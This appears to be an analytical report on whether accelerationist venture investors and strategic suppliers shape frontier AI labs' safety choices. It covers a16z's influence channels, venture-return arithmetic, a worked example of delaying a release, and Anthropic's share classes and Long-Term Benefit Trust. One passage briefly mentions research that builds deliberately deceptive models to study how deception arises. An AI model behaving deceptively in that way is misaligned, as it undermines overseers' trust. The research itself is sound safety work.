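| Channel | What we should see if it operates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which founders get money | Cautious founders get less money or worse terms, and can't make up the difference elsewhere | Accelerationist firms back cautious founders, or those founders raise as much from others |
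| Contract rights | Investors use a veto or a funding condition to change a test, a release or a safety budget | Investors use their rights only to protect their money |
| Advice, hiring networks and social approval | A lab's views and staff move towards the investor's over the years after it invests | The lab held those views already, or similar labs move the same way without such an investor |
| Founders adjusting in advance | Labs drop safety commitments before they raise money from accelerationists, without a request | Labs raise money easily while advertising their caution |
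| Changing the law | The investors' campaign defeats or weakens a rule, and labs then do less than it would have required | The rule would have failed anyway, or labs take the same precautions without it |
| Public attacks on cautious labs | Labs retreat after an attack, or rivals avoid making similar commitments | The target keeps its position and loses little money, staff or business |

### Money, contracts and advice

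Investors can influence labs with the least effort by choosing founders who already want to move fast, because they then don't have to persuade them. This changes the industry only if the cautious founders they reject struggle to raise money elsewhere. a16z's record fits this account poorly, since it helped fund Safe Superintelligence. A lab's name proves little about its conduct, but a firm that avoided cautious founders on principle would probably not have invested. Johnston's survey doesn't settle whether a16z selects founders this way either, because he picked what he considered its most notorious investments and did not compare them with the worst ones at another large firm.

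An investor's contract rights affect safety only if they cover something relevant to it and the investor is willing to use them. The best-documented condition at OpenAI concerned the company's structure. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that SoftBank invested $30 billion with the right to take back $10 billion if a planned restructuring stalled. The Information reported that OpenAI also said it would remove the limits on what its investors could earn. Such terms could affect safety by weakening the non-profit that controlled the company, but any investor seeking a return had reason to ask for them.

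Investors can also influence labs through advice, though more slowly. *How Andreessen Horowitz Disrupted VC* (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) describes a "full-stack support model" for founders, in which the firm offers help with running the company as well as money. An investor that introduces a founder to staff, customers and other investors has many chances to pass on its views, and the founder may come to want its approval.

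Research on executives suggests that investors' beliefs could shape the labs, but only over years. *Selection or Socialization* (2025) matched executives' careers with their political donations at 823 American firms between 2000 and 2022. It found evidence that executives drifted towards the politics of a partisan chief executive, but the drift became detectable only after they had worked together for several years. Partisan chief executives were no more likely than others to appoint people who already agreed with them. An executive works closely with the chief executive and depends on him for promotion, whereas an investor with a fraction of 1% of OpenAI has much less contact with its staff and much less power over them. If a16z's views spread in this way, they should spread first at the smaller labs whose funding rounds it led.

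Employees can also sort themselves between labs according to their views. For *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, Liz Hoffman (2026) interviewed David Ulevitch, an a16z partner, about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over control of how the US government uses its models. OpenAI had been more accommodating, and Ulevitch expected the difference to be a "sorting algorithm" for employees. If he is right, cautious staff will gather at Anthropic, and OpenAI will become more permissive without any pressure from investors. A researcher comparing the two labs could easily mistake the effect of this sorting for the influence of their investors.

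### Adjusting in advance

Founders may also guess what investors want and change course before anyone asks. This leaves almost no record, so the best evidence comes from interviews. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) asked 23 people at 20 early-stage American AI start-ups how their companies dealt with pressure from investors, customers and regulators. The start-ups had raised less than $50 million or had got no further than a Series B, usually the second large funding round.

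The founders changed how they described their work more than how they did it. Many called their products "AI" because outsiders expected it, although they thought the term vague. One explained that if accuracy came out below 90%, the company could switch to a more lenient measure, because people only wanted to see a number starting with nine. Another trained his models on more varied data, which made them more reliable in real use but lowered their headline score, so he lost credibility against competitors with easier data. Inside the companies, the founders still selected data carefully, and one company had academics check its models independently.

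A frontier lab could likewise talk boldly to investors while testing carefully. But outsiders can hold a lab to the promises in its published safety framework, so a lab that cut those promises to please investors would lose a safeguard even if its tests stayed the same for a while. The investors in these interviews wanted growth and impressive numbers, and Winecoff and Watkins do not report that these investors wanted AI to develop faster as a matter of principle.

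Founders can use investors' public statements to guess what those investors want. In late 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a group set up by General Catalyst and other venture firms, announced AI guidelines and a pledge. Andreessen responded "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). A founder who hoped for a16z's money would have learned that signing would not help, but one who hoped for General Catalyst's had a reason to sign. Disagreement between investors therefore limits the pressure on founders. Some of the founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed avoided venture capital by crowdfunding, but a company that needs billions for chips can't do that.

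### Law and public attacks

An investor can try to change the law without owning any part of a lab. In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026) cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call a16z first before they act on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist effectively had a veto over proposed rules, which the White House denied. The firm and its founders gave more than $115 million in the election cycle, making them its largest disclosed donors. Morrow and Mascorro, of the advocacy news outlet More Perfect Union, treat that money as an investment and ask what return Andreessen expects on it.

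If such lobbying succeeds, it should lower the legal standard for every lab, including those that accelerationists do not own. Comparing a16z's labs with the others would then miss the effect. Evidence has to come from particular bills and what labs did after those bills failed.

Events in September 2026 show that this evidence is hard to interpret. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the labs want someone to slow them down, which is some evidence against the idea that accelerationist owners set their positions. The same article quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." a16z has made this argument for years, but officials had their own reasons to worry about China, so Bessent's words don't show that the firm persuaded him.

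Public attacks on one lab can influence others, if rivals learn to avoid similar commitments. Ulevitch contrasted himself with Amodei by saying that he did not have "a God complex". Six months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, so the criticism didn't silence him. It is unknown whether it made other chief executives more careful about what they promised.

Criticism from a government official carries extra weight, because governments award contracts and write rules. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and himself a venture investor, criticised safety groups. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former a16z general partner, joined the argument afterwards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, told TechCrunch for its article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that he thought Sacks was worried because the safety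 movement was growing. Steinhauser was guessing at Sacks's motive, and his own group is part of that movement.

### Research on investors' politics outside AI

In *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, Wu, Symitsi and Bozos (2024) studied whether venture investors favour founders who share their politics. They used political donations to measure how closely each firm's partners matched the company's chief executive in 37,717 American deals from 2000 to 2021. They then compared each funded company with similar companies that the same firm had not funded, from the same year, industry, stage and state. A deal was about 13% more likely when the partners and chief executive were more politically similar.

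Investors and companies with similar politics might be brought together by something else, such as moving in the same circles. To deal with this, Wu and colleagues used the spread of Sinclair, an American broadcaster whose arrival in a local television market tends to move residents' views to the right. Sinclair mostly chose markets where stations were for sale, so its arrival had little to do with local start-ups. Compared with other pairs of investors and companies, the pairs affected by its arrival became 29.3% more likely to make a deal.

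Zhang found a smaller effect using a different measure, the gap in presidential vote shares between the investor's county and the start-up's. When the gap widened by one standard deviation, the chance of an investment fell by 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points from a usual rate of roughly 9.4%, a relative drop of about 8%.

Researchers agree much less about what happens after the investment. Wu and colleagues found that a one-unit rise in their similarity index lowered the chance of a successful sale or listing by 5%, which they attribute to groupthink. *Political Polarization and Venture Capital Investment* (Chen, Cumming and colleagues, 2025) used American data from 1990 to 2021 and also found fewer successful sales and listings, and fewer investors in each deal. *The Cost of Friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2012) found that venture capitalists did worse when they invested alongside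 people like themselves. But Paaso (2025), in *Discussion of Homroy and Mkrtchyan (2025)*, lists two other studies that found better performance after political matches. He doubts some of the larger estimates, including one that matching doubles a company's chance of listing.

Paaso also argues that researchers don't yet know whether matching comes from liking people of one's own party or from sharing their view of how the world works. The belief view depends on the second explanation. If partners choose companies only because they feel comfortable with fellow Republicans or Democrats, those choices are weak evidence of which policies they would push the companies to adopt.

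*The Politics of Venture Capital Investment*, whose abstract LunarCrush quotes, covers deals from 2020 to 2023 and finds that partners are less likely to replace a chief executive from their own party, even when the company does badly. Shared beliefs could work in the same way at a lab. An accelerationist investor could affect safety without demanding faster releases, by continuing to back a like-minded chief executive after a failure that would make another owner ask questions.

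*Essays on Political Economy and Venture Capital* (Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing whether investors' beliefs change what companies do. Wu studied whether companies patented more when their investors' politics matched those of the federal government. Companies whose investors were aligned with liberal administrations produced more patents, including more green ones, and the rise was clearest after Barack Obama's election in 2008. This is some evidence that investors' politics can affect which technologies a company develops. But Wu attributes much of the effect to investors' optimism about policy and easier access to government money, so investors with the same politics might have had no such effect under an administration they weren't aligned with. The University of Leeds has embargoed the full thesis until 2029, so outsiders can't yet examine the size of the effect.

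A company may act in line with its investors' beliefs because its founders held them from the start, which complicates all these results. Kovács and Sels, in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, studied 1,125 American start-ups and found that founders tend to team up with people who share their politics, after allowing for gender, age, location and industry. De Figueiredo, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Polarization, Nonpartisans, and Entrepreneurial Team Performance*, found that this tendency grew among venture-backed teams in California between 2007 and 2019.

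### From start-ups to frontier labs

These studies measure party politics, which is a poor guide to views on AI because two Republicans can disagree about whether to slow it down. They also count deals, sales and patents, and none measures how carefully a company tests a dangerous product. There are too few frontier labs to detect a 13% shift among them statistically.

The effects are also likely to be weakest at the largest labs. Wu and colleagues found that politically matched investors tended to invest early and alone. In OpenAI's March 2026 round, by contrast, two dozen financial institutions shared a small part of a very large company, and a lab in that position can replace any one of them. Mistral in 2023 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 were much closer to the companies in the study. Their founders were still choosing their first backers, which is when an investor's beliefs had the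 best chance of mattering.

In one respect, the largest labs may be more exposed to investors' influence than an ordinary start-up. Wu and colleagues found that the harm from shared politics shrank among companies that lobbied or held government contracts, and that a match with the president's party improved results. Frontier labs lobby heavily and sell to governments. An investor whom White House officials call first can therefore be valuable to a lab even with a small stake, although a chief executive might court such an investor for commercial reasons alone.

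## The view that the pursuit of returns explains it

Some critics of a16z think its founders' beliefs make little difference, because any profit-seeking investor would press the labs in the same direction. On this view, Andreessen's manifesto only justifies what his firm would do anyway. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that he wants markets alone to decide how people use technology, which favours venture capitalists like him. It also says that he wrote earlier essays to support his investments.

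The view could be right even if Andreessen is sincere. People easily come to believe what benefits them financially, and someone else with the same shares might have reached the same opinions. If the view is right, firms that keep quiet about the pace of AI, such as Thrive and Sequoia, can be expected to press labs about as hard as a16z does.

### How a venture fund makes its money

Most venture investments lose money. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures showing that 65% of investment rounds returned less than the sum invested, and only 4% returned more than ten times as much. a16z published similar figures in Dixon (2015), *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, which used records from Horsley Bridge, an investor in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments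 produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on more of their investments than the good funds did, but their big winners returned almost 70 times the investment, compared with about 20 times for the good funds.

Suppose a $1 billion fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies. Thirteen return nothing, six double the money and one returns it 40 times over. The fund ends with $2.6 billion, $2 billion of it from the single winner. The general partners take a fifth of the profit, or $320 million. If the winner had failed too, the fund would have ended with $600 million and the partners would have had no profit to share.

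The fund can't lose more than $50 million on any of these companies, however much damage the company does, because shareholders do not have to pay a company's debts. One success on that scale pays for 40 failures, so the fund can sensibly back a plan that will probably fail.

In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) use this arithmetic to argue that venture investors now do more to persuade founders to gamble than to stop them from wasting money, the role legal scholars had long described. Founders usually have most of their wealth and their careers tied up in one company and would often prefer a safer plan. Investors therefore offer an unwritten bargain. In return for pursuing rapid growth, founders can sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles and get a soft landing if it fails.

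Preferred shares add to the pressure to take risks. If investors have put in $50 million and the company sells for $50 million, they take all of it and the founder gets nothing, so the founder has little to lose by gambling. Employees, customers and the public bear some of the risk, though they had no part in the deal.

Broughman and Wansley describe "blitzscaling", a strategy that includes releasing unfinished products and neglecting legal compliance to grow faster. Reid Hoffman co-wrote a book on the strategy, yet he accepts more AI regulation than Andreessen does. This supports the view that the push for speed comes from the venture business and doesn't depend on accelerationism. The theory also offers a financial reason for loyalty to founders. Founders Fund ruled out replacing a founder with an outside chief executive, and a firm known for such loyalty can win deals against rivals that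 offer a higher price. An investor that stands by a chief executive after a safety failure may be protecting this reputation, whether or not it shares his views.

Broughman and Wansley worked out their theory on a hypothetical contract and illustrated it with companies such as Uber and WeWork, so it is untested on AI labs. The return pressure it describes should be strongest at young labs, where investors have much more to gain from a gamble than late investors in OpenAI do. An investor who bought into Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion would make 70 times its money if the lab became worth $840 billion, about what OpenAI was worth in March 2026. For an investor who bought into OpenAI at its March price to make the same multiple, OpenAI would have to be worth about $60 trillion, roughly half of the world's annual output. Investors' beliefs should also matter most at young labs, so it is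 hard to separate the two influences by comparing large labs with small ones.

Funds also have to sell their stakes. Investors usually judge a fund by its yearly rate of return, which falls the longer a given gain takes. A tenfold gain is about 33% a year over eight years and about 29% over nine. Fund managers therefore want their companies to go public or be bought soon. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A few weeks of extra testing would hardly change a listing date, but a long pause could. An investor close to a sale also has good reason to fear a scandal, and may want the lab to be more careful for a while.

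### A worked example of a delay

Labs compete to offer the newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The report also counts harm to third parties as a market failure.

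In an example with invented numbers, a fund owns 1% of a lab worth $800 billion. Delaying a release to run more safety tests would cost the lab $16 billion in value. Skipping the delay would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would destroy $320 billion of the lab's value and do $2 trillion of harm to other people.

The delay would cost the fund 1% × $16 billion = $160 million.

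Skipping it would cost the fund, on average, 1% × 1% × $320 billion = $32 million.

The fund is better off by $128 million if the lab skips the tests. Society's expected loss from the accident is 1% × ($320 billion + $2,000 billion) = $23.2 billion, which is more than the $16 billion cost of the delay. The size of the fund's stake doesn't change its choice, since an owner of 10% would face ten times the cost and ten times the expected loss. An investor like Amazon would make the same choice as a small venture fund, and neither would need any particular belief about technology to make it.

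Now suppose that one fund accepts the estimate of one percentage point and another thinks that the risk is zero. Both prefer to skip the tests. The fund that accepts the estimate would want the delay only if the added chance p were large enough that

p × $320 billion > $16 billion,

which means more than five percentage points. Below that level, a fund that cares only about its return makes the same choice whether or not it believes in the risk.

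The result changes if the fund gives some weight to other people. Its 1% share of the outside harm is $20 billion, and a one-point chance of that is worth $200 million. If the fund multiplies this by a weight w, it prefers the delay when

$32 million + w × $200 million > $160 million,

so w has to be above 0.64. The table shows how the threshold moves.

| What the fund counts | Added chance of an accident above which it prefers the delay |
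|---|---|
| Only its own return | 5 points |
| Only its own return, but courts make the lab pay for the harm until it is bankrupt | 2 points |
| Its own return and half of its 1% share of the outside harm | 1.2 points |
| Its own return and all of that share | 0.69 points |

Even full legal liability would not make the fund want the delay at a one-point added risk, because the fund can't lose more than its $8 billion stake, and 1% of that is $80 million. The bottom row poses a problem for the view that only returns matter. A fund that counts all of its share of the outside harm would want the delay at any added risk above 0.69 points, unless its partners believed the risk was zero. Investors' beliefs about risk therefore matter most when the investors care about people outside the company.

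The example depends heavily on the cost of delay. If the delay cost the lab less than $3.2 billion, the fund would also want the delay. CNA reported that Anthropic sold $11.6 billion of services in the second quarter of 2026, so $3.2 billion was about 25 days of its sales. An investor who wants only profit could accept a short delay, unless customers who left during it never came back.

The comparison with society's loss also assumes that the delay hurts only the lab. If people who had to wait for the model lost a total of more than $7.2 billion, the tests would no longer be worth their cost. Andreessen would expect a larger loss, since he thinks innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. But if customers bought a rival's model in the meantime, part of the lab's loss would be the rival's gain, and the tests would cost society less than $16 billion.

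Some of the outside harm reaches investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A fund with many AI companies has more to lose from an accident than the example assumes. But it would have to lose another $12.8 billion on its other holdings to reverse its choice, about a seventh of everything a16z managed in March 2026. A fund's limited partners, such as pension schemes, own shares across the economy and would bear more of the damage, but they do not make the fund's decisions.

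Companies also write their prospectuses for potential shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus gives little space to the risks for everyone else. After a lab goes public, ordinary shareholders can press it to move faster. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts could call Anthropic slow and too safe even if waiting had been the right decision.

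### Whether customers will pay for safety

A lab can also make money from being safe. Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). If skipping its tests made customers distrust a lab enough to cut its value by more than 1.6%, the fund in the example would want the tests for profit alone.

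Anthropic's growth fits this claim. CNA reported that by October 2026 nearly 12,000 organisations were each spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. But many of them use its model Claude to write software and may have chosen it because it writes good code. Customers also have more reason to pay for protection against a chatbot that insults their own clients or leaks their data than for protection against an attack on somebody else.

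*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of safety research. It considers three commercial reasons for such work: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Of the 80 papers, 39% were about improving this kind of feedback.

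None of the papers dealt specifically with the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and only one involved building a deliberately deceptive model to study how deception arises and whether safety techniques remove it. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do either kind of work. Anthropic has since published several studies of deceptive models, so either the work was more profitable than Delaney and colleagues expected or Anthropic's staff had other motives. The analysis left out companies' values because the researchers could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research.

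### Tsoy's model of spending on safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) used game theory to work out how much companies would spend on safety if they cared only about profit. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice, which damages a business's reputation or brings a fine. The provider bears none of these costs directly. It first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then bargains with the provider over a fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and chooses how much to sell.

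The cost to a business of each unit it sells is

c = a + b / Nᵝ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained system, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents. N is the total amount of useful safety training, which is the business's own training plus the part of the provider's that helps with that business's task. Training by the provider on n examples is equivalent to only n^ρ of the business's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

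The businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its competitors. The provider can profit from safety as well, since it can charge more for a safer system. But it pays for all of its training and receives only part of the benefit. If the businesses pay by subscription and also do some training themselves, the provider does this fraction of the amount that would be best for all the companies together:

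φ^(1/(1 − ρ)),

where φ is its bargaining power, meaning the share of the gain from each deal that it can claim. If φ and ρ are both a half, the provider does a quarter of the ideal amount.

This model has no accelerationists or outside investors, but the provider can still spend too little on safety. Low spending at a real lab is therefore weak evidence that its owners' beliefs caused it. Tsoy also found that splitting the existing accident costs between the provider and the businesses would change only the fee, because the provider would pass its share on. Extra liability would raise spending on safety if training could prevent most of the extra accident costs. Otherwise it could lower spending by making the whole business less profitable.

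Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and, in the main analysis, any harm from accidents to consumers that businesses don't pay for. In the model, safety training costs money but takes no time, so a careful provider never loses customers by releasing late. The results are purely theoretical and assume that the AI system changes the market only slightly. They apply best to everyday failures that embarrass paying customers, which is also where Amodei's argument is strongest. The worked example is about harm to people who are not customers, where neither bargaining nor competition gives the lab much reason to wait.

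### Acts that cost the investor money

An investor may favour a quick release for profit, out of conviction or for both reasons. Acts that cost the investor money are better evidence of conviction, provided that someone with the same shares and information but without those beliefs would have acted differently. If skipping the tests in the example added ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, the fund's expected loss would be $320 million, twice the cost of the delay. A fund that still pressed for release would give up $160 million on average. Its partners might not see this as a sacrifice if they thought the risk was zero, but their beliefs would still have changed what they did.

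This test is hard to apply to real decisions because outsiders rarely know what an investor thought the risk was at the time, and a loss on one deal can be good business if it attracts other founders. Political spending is also ambiguous. The $115 million that a16z and its founders gave in the election cycle was about 0.13% of the money the firm managed, so a very small rise in the value of its investments would have repaid it. But every AI investor gains from lighter regulation, and a firm that cared only about profit might have let the others pay. That is some evidence of conviction, although a16z may also have been buying access for itself.

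The same standard applies to labs and investors that promise caution. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the power to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic, when addressing investors, played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has made at least one, since the Pentagon barred it as a supplier after it refused to lift limits on military use of its models.

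A fund that supported the delay in the original example would also lose $128 million on average, or 1.6% of its stake.

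## The view that founders hold the power

Venture investors may have little influence over what frontier labs do. They own small stakes in the largest labs, compete to buy them, and can't give the founders orders. If their influence is this limited, a lab's safety posture depends mainly on what its founders want, and an accelerationist shareholder matters little more than any other small shareholder. Critics who blame investors' beliefs and critics who blame their wish for profit both assume that investors can change a lab's behavior.

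One test of this view is who would win a vote if founders and investors disagreed. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that investors could not replace OpenAI's board, because a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director. The other labs have different arrangements.

### xAI and Mistral

Musk holds about 82% of SpaceX's votes, so he can win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, and the five directors from the investment business need his support to keep their seats. Selling more shares to the public would barely weaken him. If he kept all of his own, other shareholders' votes would have to more than quadruple to match his. His co-founders at xAI have left, so founder control there means control by him alone.

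Mistral is harder to judge. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion round in Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company and took a seat on a committee that advises Mistral on strategy. ASML can't outvote the other shareholders with 11%, but it is less clear whether the three founders can, because shareholders in a private company can agree on vetoes and board appointments in a secret contract. Venture firms led Mistral's first three rounds, when they had the bargaining power to ask for such terms.

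### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's arrangements are easier to see because it has gone public. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The prospectus Anthropic filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share.

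| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic investors, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board; no general votes | No |
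| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The seven co-founders have about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options and awards, according to prospectus figures that Financial Express published. That is roughly a tenth of the company, but the Class F share gives them a majority of the votes. An outside investor who owned 10% of the Class A shares would have about 5% of the general votes. When Anthropic issues new stock, the founders' voting percentage stays fixed while everyone else's holding is diluted.

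Dario Amodei can't use the 50.1% alone. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, which holds the share, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, Founder LLC generally has to cast its votes in proportion to those of the Class A holders, and outside shareholders could then decide the result. On a yes-or-no question, the founders can fail to reach a majority only if one of them abstains or leaves.

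The founders' control can also expire. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need several years to replace it.

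Before the listing, venture investors had more direct influence. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, shows that holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. If she did not approve certain issues of new stock, existing investors received extra protection. An earlier version of the charter required either her approval or that of 61% of the directors for decisions on a secret list of matters. Public shareholders now fill that seat in a general vote, which the founders control.

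Existing investors had to approve the founders' new powers, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked them to do so. They gave up influence shortly before a record listing, which suggests that they valued the shares more than the votes.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because the law allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. In 2023 it therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees originally elected one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum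 on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how that number would rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money.

The trust now has the right to elect four of seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it had four trustees and an empty seat in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

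The trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive, but directors they elect could vote to do so. They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives their directors time to object.

The trust's board majority is weaker than it appears. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors freely but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the fourth. The founders are likely to control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories, so its account is second-hand. If it is correct, the trust can't form a majority that the founders oppose, though the founders also need a director nominated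 by the trust to form one.

Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust directors on a board of six, and under the charter at the time the chief executive could break a tie.

According to Mowshowitz, founders and employees can together overrule the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, because the design was untested and might need correcting. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter, which let Anthropic convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. He inferred that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was not public. The employees' new Class E votes probably supply part of the necessary majority, since they cover only a few protected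 matters. If so, the trust's survival depends partly on Anthropic's staff, many of whom own stock and would lose money if caution lowered its price.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Fortune (2026) reports a broader worry among scholars, who call it the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars argue that such guardians may harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended.

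### Suppliers that own shares

Strategic investors have more leverage over the labs than venture firms do, and they don't need votes to use it. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price. Their shares carry no general votes, but Anthropic buys computing from them and relies on them to reach customers. About 48% of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Those companies sell competing AI models, so they could promote their own or offer Anthropic worse terms.

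Supply contracts can push a lab to release models early, even if no one asks it to. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Some of its cloud contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized, slightly less than the amount due within a year. If it delayed a model for more testing, it would lose sales while still owing these payments.

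Anthropic could afford to do so for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected another $79.4 billion from the listing. Together, these would cover the coming year's commitments about three times over, before salaries and other costs. The remaining $825.6 billion in commitments is due later, and Anthropic can pay it only if revenue grows or investors provide more money.

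Anthropic rents computing from a rival, SpaceX's xAI division, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Musk has no seat on Anthropic's board, but he could impose that cost on the company or threaten to do so.

At OpenAI, Amazon's leverage comes from the $35 billion that it will pay only after a listing or a technological milestone. That is nearly four times the most that all the financial institutions in the round, other than SoftBank, could have invested together. OpenAI can refuse to hurry, but it would then get the money later or not at all. Amazon had ordinary business reasons to want both the listing and the milestone, so the condition is evidence of pressure for returns, not of ideology.

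Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic with computing, it would reduce the value of a stake worth more than $100 billion and lose a very large customer. A supplier in that position is more likely to bargain over prices and capacity than to interfere with a safety test, although it would still gain from earlier releases that increased demand for its computing.

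### The next round of funding

Founders with voting control still can't make anyone buy new shares. A lab that needs more money every year has to please prospective investors, and its founders may avoid decisions that would put those investors off. OpenAI's difficulty in filling its latest round shows that this pressure exists even at a lab whose shareholders can't elect its board.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, go further and argue that investors will not let the labs slow down, because they have bet on speed and the money already spent can't be recovered. They cite compute agreements worth up to $517 billion that Anthropic signed in the eleven months to August 2026. Agreements of this size make a long pause expensive, but they don't show that any investor has refused to fund a lab because it slowed down.

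Anthropic's listing is some evidence against this argument. The company warned buyers that their votes would generally not affect any outcome and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 a share Anthropic had first proposed, and the company increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. But investors may have read the warnings as routine legal language, and their patience would matter more after a costly delay than on the day they bought.

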